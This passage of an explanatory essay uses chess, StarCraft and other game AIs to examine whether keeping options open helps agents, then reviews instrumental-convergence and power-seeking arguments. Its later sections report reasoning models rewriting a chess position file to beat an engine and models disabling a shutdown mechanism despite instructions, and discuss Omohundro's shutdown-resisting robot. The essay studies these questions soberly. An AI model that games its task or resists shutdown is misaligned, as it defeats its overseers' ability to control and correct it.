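The combined reward makes KataGo play for extra points when they are fairly safe, even at a small risk that a program maximising only its chance of winning would avoid. Because the arctangent levels off, KataGo gains little by gambling on a very large victory. Wu added the reward to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which one player starts with extra stones.

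## Real-time strategy games: economy against early attack

Unlike chess players, who start with complete armies, StarCraft players begin with a few workers and have to produce everything else. They can spend their minerals on soldiers, who can fight soon, or on more workers and bases, which bring in more minerals later. Investing in the economy keeps options open because those later minerals can buy any kind of army, but only if the player survives long enough to spend them.

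### How long a worker takes to pay for itself

In the original StarCraft, a worker costs 50 minerals and takes 300 frames to produce, at about 24 frames a second. In *Build Order Optimization in StarCraft*, Churchill and Buro estimated from professional games that a worker mines 0.045 minerals per frame. At that rate, it mines back its cost in 50/0.045 ≈ 1,111 frames. Including production, the total is 1,411 frames, or about 59 seconds.

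Minerals do not help in a fight until they have become soldiers. A Dragoon, a common ranged soldier, takes another 600 frames. If a fight begins t frames after the player orders a worker, the worker changes the amount the player can have spent on soldiers by

0.045 × (t − 900) − 50 minerals.

This leaves out gas, the second resource, and the buildings a player needs to support more units.

| Time from ordering the worker to the fight | Change in spending on soldiers |
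|---|---|
| 900 frames (38 seconds) | −50 |
| 1,500 frames (63 seconds) | −23 |
| 2,011 frames (84 seconds) | 0 |
| 3,000 frames (125 seconds) | +45 |
| 4,500 frames (188 seconds) | +112 |

If an attack comes after 1,500 frames, five extra workers have cost the defender slightly more than a Zealot, a basic soldier worth 100 minerals. After 4,500 frames, they have paid for more than five additional Zealots. An early attack can also kill the workers before they earn back their cost.

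The choice between workers and soldiers is hardest at the start. Making a worker takes 300 frames, and in that time a player's first four workers mine 54 minerals, barely enough to pay for one more. Buying a soldier at this point delays the next worker and everything that worker would have mined.

Early setbacks matter more than late ones, as Dor explains in the book *StarCraft*. In a tournament game in 2009–10, Greg Fields started building a second base early, and his opponent's scouting worker harassed the worker building it. Fields accidentally cancelled the construction while trying to switch workers. He lost only 100 minerals and some time, but conceded at once.

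### Planning for a date that the opponent can choose

Churchill and Buro wrote a program that searches for the fastest way to produce a given set of units and buildings. For plans lasting up to about four minutes, a version that took some shortcuts matched or beat the speed of professional players about 90% of the time. The fastest plan for a known goal never saves minerals when it could already spend them on the next step. Unspent minerals keep options open but earn nothing. Churchill and Buro note that saving can still be vital later in the game, when players need to respond to combat.

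Their program needed someone to choose the goal, and it ignored the opponent. In *Robust Continuous Build-Order Optimization in StarCraft*, Churchill, Buro and Kelly replaced the fixed goal with "army value", the total resources spent on soldiers. They first searched for the plan with the highest army value at frame 4,500. That plan built up the economy and delayed most of the soldiers, so its army value more than doubled in the last 200 frames.

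This plan had an army value of only 100 at frame 3,500, while an opponent who planned to attack then could have 300. Planning for frame 3,500 instead would not solve the problem, because the opponent could attack even earlier.

Churchill and colleagues therefore maximised the area under the curve of army value over time. This is the same as maximising average army value, so it suits a player who thinks an attack is equally likely at any moment. The resulting plan produced soldiers much earlier and ended with almost as large an army.

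The method was tested in UAlbertaBot, a program that won a major StarCraft tournament for programs in 2013. Against the ten best programs of 2017, UAlbertaBot won 37.2% of its games with the method and 27.7% with hand-written rules for choosing which units to build. Against the top five, it won 32.8% and 14.4%, respectively. The comparison does not measure how much having soldiers early helped, because the version with hand-written rules had not been maximising army value at a single date.

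The new version lost a few more games than the old one to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which sometimes attacked with invisible soldiers. The hand-written rules included building units that could detect these soldiers, but army value didn't count this ability. A player with a large army can therefore still lack the units needed to answer a particular attack.

### Greed, safety and the rush

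Players call a plan greedy if it puts so much into the economy that it leaves few soldiers. A rush gives up economic growth to attack as early as possible, and a safe plan includes enough defence to survive one. Each tends to beat one of the others:

- A rush beats greed because it arrives before the extra workers have paid off. Liquipedia's *Terran Counter to Greedy Zerg* likewise recommends aggression against greedy players.
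- Safe play beats a rush because the defences hold and the attacker has a weaker economy afterwards.
- Greed beats safe play because the safe player has paid for defences that nobody tests, so the greedy player can later afford a larger army.

Liquipedia's *Zerg Strategy* compares games between two players of the Zerg, one of StarCraft's three factions, to rock-paper-scissors. To see what follows from such a cycle, suppose the three plans have these chances of winning:

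| Player's plan | Against greed | Against safe play | Against a rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Safe play | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Rush | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Greed keeps the most options open for later, but an opponent who knows a player is always greedy can rush every time and win 70% of the games. Always rushing is just as easy to exploit. A player who chooses greed 40% of the time, safe play 40% and a rush 20% wins half the games whatever the opponent does. For example, an opponent who always rushes wins 0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 50%.

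A perfect chess player could announce the next move without losing anything, because the opponent sees each move before replying. StarCraft players act simultaneously and cannot see most of what their opponent is doing, so being predictable is a weakness. This is a reason to avoid any fixed preference, including one for flexibility.

Knowing the opponent's plan improves a player's chance of winning. If the opponent uses the 40–40–20 mix and the player learns each time which plan is coming, the best replies win 0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 70% = 66% of games. If the information arrives too late to start a rush, the player can only answer a greedy plan with another greedy plan, and the figure falls to 58%. Scouting therefore helps only while the player can still change plans. A worker that spends 1,000 frames scouting also fails to mine 45 minerals, nearly the cost of another worker.

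Scouts can learn a lot from buildings. According to Dor, a player needs three particular buildings before making Arbiters, flying units that make nearby soldiers invisible. Constructing these buildings gives the player the option of making Arbiters, but also warns an opponent who sees the buildings.

Real plans do not fall neatly into three kinds. An early second base may be reckless against an unknown opponent and safe once a scout has seen that no attack is coming. A player whose plan is at a disadvantage in the cycle can also win a fight by controlling the soldiers better.

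### Programs that switch between plans

Tournament programs have shown similar cycles. *Rock, Paper, StarCraft* (Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice among existing programs as a game in itself. It found that departing from the balanced mix of programs works better against an opponent who chooses badly. Against a strong opponent, the balanced mix is safer, as *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games* (Tavares, 2017) explains.

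Tavares also helped build MegaBot, which picked one of three older programs to play each match and learned from the results. It did better than any of the three alone, but finished only 7th of 16 and 9th of 22 in two tournaments because none of the three could beat the strongest opponents. The 2015 winner of one tournament, tscmoo, also learned which of its many hand-written strategies worked against each opponent, according to *StarCraft bots*, a guide for programmers.

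Researchers also use microRTS, a much smaller game, to study these choices without the engineering that StarCraft requires. Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues (2018) describe its first contest in *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition*. One of its standard opponents, WorkerRush, keeps producing workers and sends them to attack the nearest enemy. This avoids part of the usual trade-off, because workers can both mine and fight, and the player does not need a barracks first.

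Contest organisers do not consider the basic worker rush very strong, but worker rushes have troubled much more sophisticated programs. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that, on one map, could beat every earlier contest program they tested. It struggled most against Droplet, which rushed with workers and destroyed the agent's first barracks. Pure rushes did not dominate the contests, however. CoacAI won in 2020 with a mixed strategy, and a program trained by deep reinforcement learning first won in 2023.

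Training rewards can make an agent favor combat units. In *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023), an agent received 10 points for winning, 4 for producing a combat unit and 1 for producing a worker, so three combat units were worth more than a win. Such rewards speed up learning because the agent gets feedback before the game ends, but they also fix part of the strategy in advance.

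A more recent microRTS program chooses its strategy during the game. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, combined a neural network that controls the units with a "strategist" that gives it commands. The strategist chooses among 192 combinations of economy, types of soldier, attack or defence, and use of workers. It compares its observations of the opponent with opponents from training, and usually chooses again every 150 time steps.

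Leenders and colleagues compared it with a program that had the same basic network and amount of training but no strategist. Against the two strongest opponents that neither program had met in training, the program with the strategist had win rates of 97% and 34%, compared with 55% and 1% for the program without one.

The improvement may have had little to do with choosing when to attack. A command to grow the economy raised the number of new workers from 0.91 to 2.23 over the next 300 time steps, and commands to build certain soldiers worked every time. But a command to attack did not measurably move the army forward, and a command to harass the enemy did not send more workers into the enemy's half. The network met the researchers' criteria for following these two commands 79% of the time, probably by doing things it would have done anyway.

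### Why AlphaStar trained in a league

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar beat two professional players 5–0 each in December 2018. According to DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), the program at first favoured risky rushes during training, such as attacks with defensive towers called Photon Cannons or with invisible Dark Templars. It later dropped these for other strategies, including one that put more workers than usual at a base. A likely reason is that rushes work well only until opponents learn to defend.

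AlphaStar learned the value of a strong economy partly from people. It began by imitating human games, and its training continued to reward it for following human strategies some of the time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report a smaller experiment in which removing all human data reduced AlphaStar's rating from 1540 to 149. On that scale, a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" player scores 603.

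AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but this method has a weakness in games where strategies beat each other in a cycle. Suppose an agent learns to rush, then to defend against rushes, then to expand greedily against its own cautious play. By then it may have forgotten how to defend, and the rush works again. The agent beats each recent version of itself without becoming harder to beat overall.

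Playing against all earlier versions reduces forgetting but wastes many games on easy opponents. Vinyals and colleagues therefore had AlphaStar play difficult opponents more often. If it beat an opponent with probability x, it chose that opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates play on the hardest ones. Suppose p = 2 and AlphaStar beats two opponents 95% and 80% of the time, but beats a third, which rushes, only half the time. The rusher would get 85% of the games. A plain average of the three win rates could hide this weakness because the other two are high.

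The opponents also had to include someone who would look for such weaknesses. In the October announcement, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind compares this to practising with a friend who tries to expose one's flaws. The league therefore contained three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** tried to beat everyone, and played against themselves, earlier agents and opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
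- **Main exploiters** looked for ways to beat the current main agents, even with plans that would fail against anyone else.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

The exploiters were regularly reset to the version that imitated people, so that they would try different strategies. In the smaller experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. Ordinary self-play reached 1519, almost as high as the method without exploiters, but it forgot more. Its win rate against the earlier version it found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods.

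Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three agents in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about three million cycles in the full league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The league trained three exploiters for every main agent, but that could explain only a small part of the difference. Newer main agents usually beat older ones, so the main agents improved overall.

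The main agents also improved against 17 test strategies from outside their training league. One was a cannon rush, in which a player builds towers near the enemy base early in the game. The researchers reported only combined results, so it is unclear how well AlphaStar handled the cannon rush.

The final version ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official server. But it played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it and prepare a strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it over repeated play.

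### Language models and the problem of saving up

Language models learn a lot about StarCraft strategy from text, but an agent also has to stick to a plan for thousands of decisions. *JEV-Star* (2026) describes a StarCraft II program in which a fast model, JEV, repeatedly chooses among the actions available. JEV can keep choosing things it can afford, spending every 50 or 100 minerals as they arrive, and never save the 400 that a new base costs. It can also switch between attacking and retreating without finishing either.

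The researchers added GPT-6 to set longer-term goals, spending priorities and conditions for attacking or falling back. The combined program won twice against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. Two wins are too few to estimate its strength, but the failure they were trying to fix shows how a series of cheap purchases, each a small commitment, can rule out an investment that would have opened up far more options. The freedom to reverse an attack at any moment is also of little use if the agent never carries one through.

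There is no clear evidence that language models in general lean towards economy or aggression. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes one game in which a model built up its economy and a large army before attacking, and another in which it defended against a large assault. The researchers picked these games as illustrations, so these examples do not show how the model usually plays.

Scoring methods can also favour one kind of play. When language models play each other in *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, their StarCraft II ratings depend on the difference in army size at the end of the match. If a match stops before either player has won, this measure favours a player who has just bought soldiers over one whose larger economy is about to pay for more.

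A fair test would need opponents with different plans. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) lists the styles of StarCraft II's built-in player as rush, timing attack, power, macro (long-term economic growth) and air. Researchers could play the same model against the rush and macro styles many times, without telling it which it faced, and record its spending on workers and soldiers before and after it scouts. A model with a fixed leaning would spend similarly against both. The MicroRTS LLM Competition, held in 2026, allows a similar comparison in the smaller game, since its six standard opponents include three that rush and CoacAI, which mixes its strategies.

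## What games can show about option preservation in open-ended worlds

Programs for chess, Othello and many less familiar games play better when they value having moves. It is tempting to conclude that agents with almost any goal would do better by keeping their options open. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Players of many games gain by keeping options open.
2. These games have different goals.
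3. So agents with most goals would gain by keeping options open in the world.

The first premise is mostly true, since seeking more moves worked better on average than seeking fewer across the Ludii games. The second premise is true in a narrower sense. Checkmating a king and surrounding territory are different goals, but in both games one player wins at the other's expense, under rules that survived because people enjoyed playing. The conclusion also covers goals such as delivering milk or curing a disease, which people pursue in a world that has no list of legal moves.

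### The chess robot

Writers on AI more often use chess as an example of a harmless goal than as evidence about preserving options. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk by an AI researcher, describes a robot that cares only about playing chess. The robot would resist shutdown, because it plays no chess while it is off. It would also copy itself to other machines and take resources, since more space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to the point about shutdown.

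Omohundro's argument does not depend on how chess is won. A robot whose goal was to win at antichess would have the same reasons to avoid being switched off, so evidence about mobility on the board does not support or weaken the argument.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of chess positions it searches. More computing power would only make it search that space better. This is true of Stockfish, which can consider only chess moves. But the post accepts that a program able to act outside the game could find the strategies Omohundro fears, so the two sides disagree mainly about which programs can do that.

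Some language-model agents can act outside the game they are playing. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to beat a chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often tampered with the game unprompted, for example by rewriting the file that stored the position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. An agent told to win at chess therefore won't necessarily limit itself to chess moves. But changing the position directly helps the agent win, so the experiment does not show that the models gathered options for later.

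Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* also uses chess to make a more modest argument. People could expect the chess computer Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves, and we might similarly predict some of an agent's steps without knowing its final goal.

### A theorem about unknown goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a result of this kind. A small example shows the idea. An agent can switch itself off for good, which we can call outcome A, or go through a door and then settle for good in room B or room C. Suppose its goal gives the three outcomes rewards of 3, 2 and 1, but we don't know which outcome gets which reward. There are six possibilities:

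| Reward for A (off) | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Door |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Door |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Door |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Door |

The door is best for four of the six goals, simply because two of the three outcomes are behind it. In general, Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards and consider every way of swapping the rewards among the states. At least as many of the resulting goals favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. This requires several conditions:

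- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent acts optimally for its goal, which consists of rewards for states.
- The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that the two match once some states swap names.
- The choice is a real fork, so the agent cannot reach the same outcomes by another route.
- In the most widely applicable version, the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future.

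Chess often violates the fork condition, because different moves can lead to the same position later. The video game Pac-Man fits the condition better. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops in a single final state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Avoiding immediate death is therefore best under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, even though most of them have nothing to do with the usual score.

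Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could obtain across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can only stay off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two. Having more options raises the average reward of the best one, and the same effect can lead a chess program that scores positions at random to favour mobility.

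The resemblance is misleading, though. A chess player knows the goal but cannot see which move achieves it, so having several moves is a form of insurance. Turner and colleagues' agent knows both its goal and the best way to reach it, and only the observer doesn't know what that goal is. An agent that most wants to be off will switch itself off at once, and one that most wants room B goes through the door to get to B and places no value on being able to choose C. A perfect chess player would have no use for spare moves either. The theorem therefore does not explain why mobility helps chess programs, nor is it confirmed by their success.

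Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened the result. In a world with four states where the agent can settle, one of which is being off, at least three-quarters of the swaps make it best to avoid being off. For Pac-Man, they suggest that perhaps only one goal in a million favours immediate death. They also dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. The result requires only that changing a setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect its choices towards different outcomes.

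Turner has since become more sceptical of the original work. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* softened an early claim but still called reasoning about noughts and crosses a strong conceptual argument for the idea. In 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, accepting the narrow technical claims but calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of rewards, since a program trained with a reward does not necessarily make that reward its goal.

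### What counts as one option?

In the three-outcome example, the result depends on counting "off" as one outcome. Suppose the machine has a small lamp that stays red, green or blue after shutdown, and we count these as three separate outcomes. If each of the five outcomes is now equally likely to have the highest reward, switching off is best for three-fifths of the goals, so counting the lamp's colours separately is enough to reverse the prediction.

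In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) enlarges this example by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a big network of states that the agent can move among but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, so engineers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland.

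Thorstad finds it plausible that a sensible agent would regard all these states as nearly the same, but points out that relying on this means giving up the counting argument. Deciding which differences matter to an agent requires an assumption about its goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need none.

The rules of a game determine what counts as one option, sometimes arbitrarily. In chess, advancing a pawn to the last rank counts as four legal moves, because the pawn can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. Players almost always choose the queen, but Shannon's formula would give 0.4 pawns for the four moves. Stockfish's programmers could test different ways of counting by having the program play thousands of games, but nobody can replay the world thousands of times to find out which count of options predicts success.

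### Useful is not the same as pursued

According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, a convergent goal would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) objects that agents aren't necessarily likely to pursue a goal just because it would be useful to them. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

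Gallow imagines an agent called Sia whose desires we draw at random. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either, whatever the acts are. But if Sia faces a series of choices, a bias appears. Suppose there are ten prizes, one a day, and Sia can take today's prize or wait for the next. The game ends once Sia takes one. The first prize is the best of the ten only 10% of the time, so Sia waits on the first day with 90% probability.

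A preference for choices that may lead to more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same decision again if it survives. With up to nine rounds, there are ten possible plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. If Sia is equally likely to adopt each plan, it starts by playing roulette 90% of the time. Sia has a 19% chance of survival if it plans to play all nine rounds.

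Thorstad adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would serve many of Thorstad's aims, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

Thorstad also doubts that swapping rewards reveals much about real agents. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but this doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more swaps that favour crime without making a crime any more likely. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but added that it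 may be hard to find rewards that don't also encourage harmful power-seeking. How hard it is depends on how training shapes goals, which we can't learn by counting swaps.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what remains true after these criticisms, which Gallow and Thorstad raised in earlier versions of their papers. Tarsney describes a situation by the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about from it. If situation X allows everything that Y allows and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose X than Y. If X extends what Y allows in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose X and would accept a small risk to get it.

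These results support some familiar claims. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it, so survival at no cost only adds possibilities. Likewise, an agent given free information can still act as it would have without it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney's rankings don't apply to Gallow's roulette, which is one such choice.

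Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every such choice and still predict what agents with random goals are likely to do. The three possible results of a chess game can illustrate the proof. Suppose a player must choose between two powers. The first lets the player rule out any one result, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets the player raise the probability of any one result to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each.

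| What the player needs | Chance of success with the first power | Chance of success with the second power |
|---|---|---|
| At least a draw | 100% | 80% |
| A win | 50% | 60% |

A player who needs only a draw should choose the first power, and one who must win should choose the second. Which power most agents would choose therefore depends on whether most are easy or hard to please. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would not have to make this choice, so Tarsney expects near-absolute power to attract almost any goal-directed agent, unless the agent is already doing well or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

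### Opponents, partners and promises

Games overstate the value of having more options than everyone else. In most two-player games, one side's loss is the other's gain, so taking away the opponent's good moves is nearly always useful. In the world, other people's options can help an agent, as when a supplier is able to deliver on time. Gallow also notes that a world without people might offer an agent fewer choices, since others often create decisions for it to make.

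Several people can have full power over the same outcome. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends are ordering pizza, and each would accept any topping that another suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. The comparison with games is fairer when people want different things and refuse to give way, because one person's power then limits another's.

Chess players also have little use for binding promises, which work by removing options. Omohundro mentions an agent that commits itself to revenge, even when revenge would harm it, in order to deter attacks. In Gallow's example, a perfect predictor gave Sia 100 paperclips yesterday if they predicted that Sia would later hand one back. If an unbound Sia learned the prediction, it would not hand one back, so the predictor would have given it nothing. On one standard theory of rational choice, Sia would give up 90 paperclips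 to avoid learning the prediction and would then hand one back, leaving it with nine. If Sia could bind itself to hand one back, it would have 99, a gain of 90 from losing the option to refuse. Games without such commitments therefore make flexibility look more valuable than it is.

### Costs, goals, rules and endings

Having a legal move does a chess player no harm. Gallow observes that outside games, choosing among more options takes more thought, and having more options than others can cause resentment. Board games leave out these drawbacks and so overstate the net value of options. StarCraft is more realistic because its players must commit workers, scout and delay their armies to have options.

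A game also has one goal, so players can gain mobility without worrying about breaking the law or hurting a friend. Games therefore overstate how far an agent with several values would go to keep its options open. They also can't show whether agents protect their goals, because a chess program has no move that changes what counts as winning. Gallow found that agents with random desires tend to favour keeping those desires in many simple cases. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rational agents need not preserve their goals.

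Fixed rules make games understate the value of options. A chess player cannot buy another queen, hire help or invent a new kind of move, but outside games, money or computing power can create further options and serve many different goals. *Toy model convergent instrumental goals* reports only mild support for instrumental convergence in a very simple world. An agent built to protect others would kill one of them if this kept another from taking risks, but such behaviour depended heavily on the situation. The post predicts a much stronger effect in richer worlds.

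An option in a game is useful only until the game ends. Games therefore understate the value of options for an agent whose project never ends, since it has more time to use them, and can overstate their value for an agent with a short task. In Gallow's example, an agent has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and gathering resources first would only delay the delivery. Turner and colleagues' theorem has the same limit, because an agent that cares only about the next moment gains nothing from the choices it will have afterwards.

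No single correction can account for these differences, because their sizes depend on the agent and its task. An agent with an endless project, few other values and easy ways to gather resources could have more use for options than any chess player, while an agent on a brief errand among people it needs to work with may have less.

### Agents built only to keep futures open

Researchers have also built agents whose only aim is to keep many futures reachable. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this, called empowerment, in 2005. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can convey to its own later observations. If the world is predictable and the agent can see it completely, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a set number of steps. A lone chess king can reach eight squares in one move from the centre and three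 from a corner, so its one-move empowerment is 3 bits in the centre and about 1.6 bits in the corner.

In experiments that Turner and colleagues cite, agents acted like adversaries when they minimised a human player's empowerment and were helpful when they maximised it.

Wissner-Gross and Freer's *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013) uses a related idea. They simulated systems that moved towards states with the greatest variety of possible future paths over a fixed period. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced, without any instruction to do so. Simulated discs also solved small puzzles that resembled tool use and cooperation.

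The pole-balancing result is impressive, but it counts as a success only because people usually want the pole upright. The same agent would fail if its task were to let the pole hang still. Wissner-Gross and Freer also had to supply a model of each small world and decide how far ahead the agent would look.

In chess, checkmate ends the game and leaves the winner no further moves, so an agent designed only to keep its options open would avoid giving checkmate.

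Empowerment also has the counting problem. An agent in front of ten light switches can produce 1,024 patterns, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment. The choice of whether to open a locked door that hides the only food gives it 1 bit. If the agent cared only about empowerment and had time for just one of these, it would choose the light switches. According to Turner and colleagues, their own measure of power gives intuitive answers in some situations where empowerment does not. However, their measure requires a distribution of goals, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

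### Testing agents outside games

Language-model agents let researchers test these ideas with less artificial tasks. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish had models work on simple problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Some models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere with it. How often they did so depended strongly on the wording of the instructions.

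This behaviour resembles that of Omohundro's chess robot, since an agent that is switched off can't solve any more problems. It is weaker evidence for a general tendency to keep options open, because the agent had to stay on to finish every task. The models may also have learned in training to remove whatever stops a program from running.

A better experiment would change the goal while keeping the world the same, as chess variants do. Researchers could give one agent many tasks on the same computer network, where it could buy extra storage, accounts and computing time at a known price. Some tasks would be long and uncertain, others would be short, and some would require the agent to shut itself down to finish. The researchers would then measure how much the agent bought beyond what each task needed. If it bought extra resources only for the long, uncertain tasks, it would be treating options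 as useful for particular goals. If it also bought them for the short tasks and put off shutting down, its preference for options would go beyond what its goals required.
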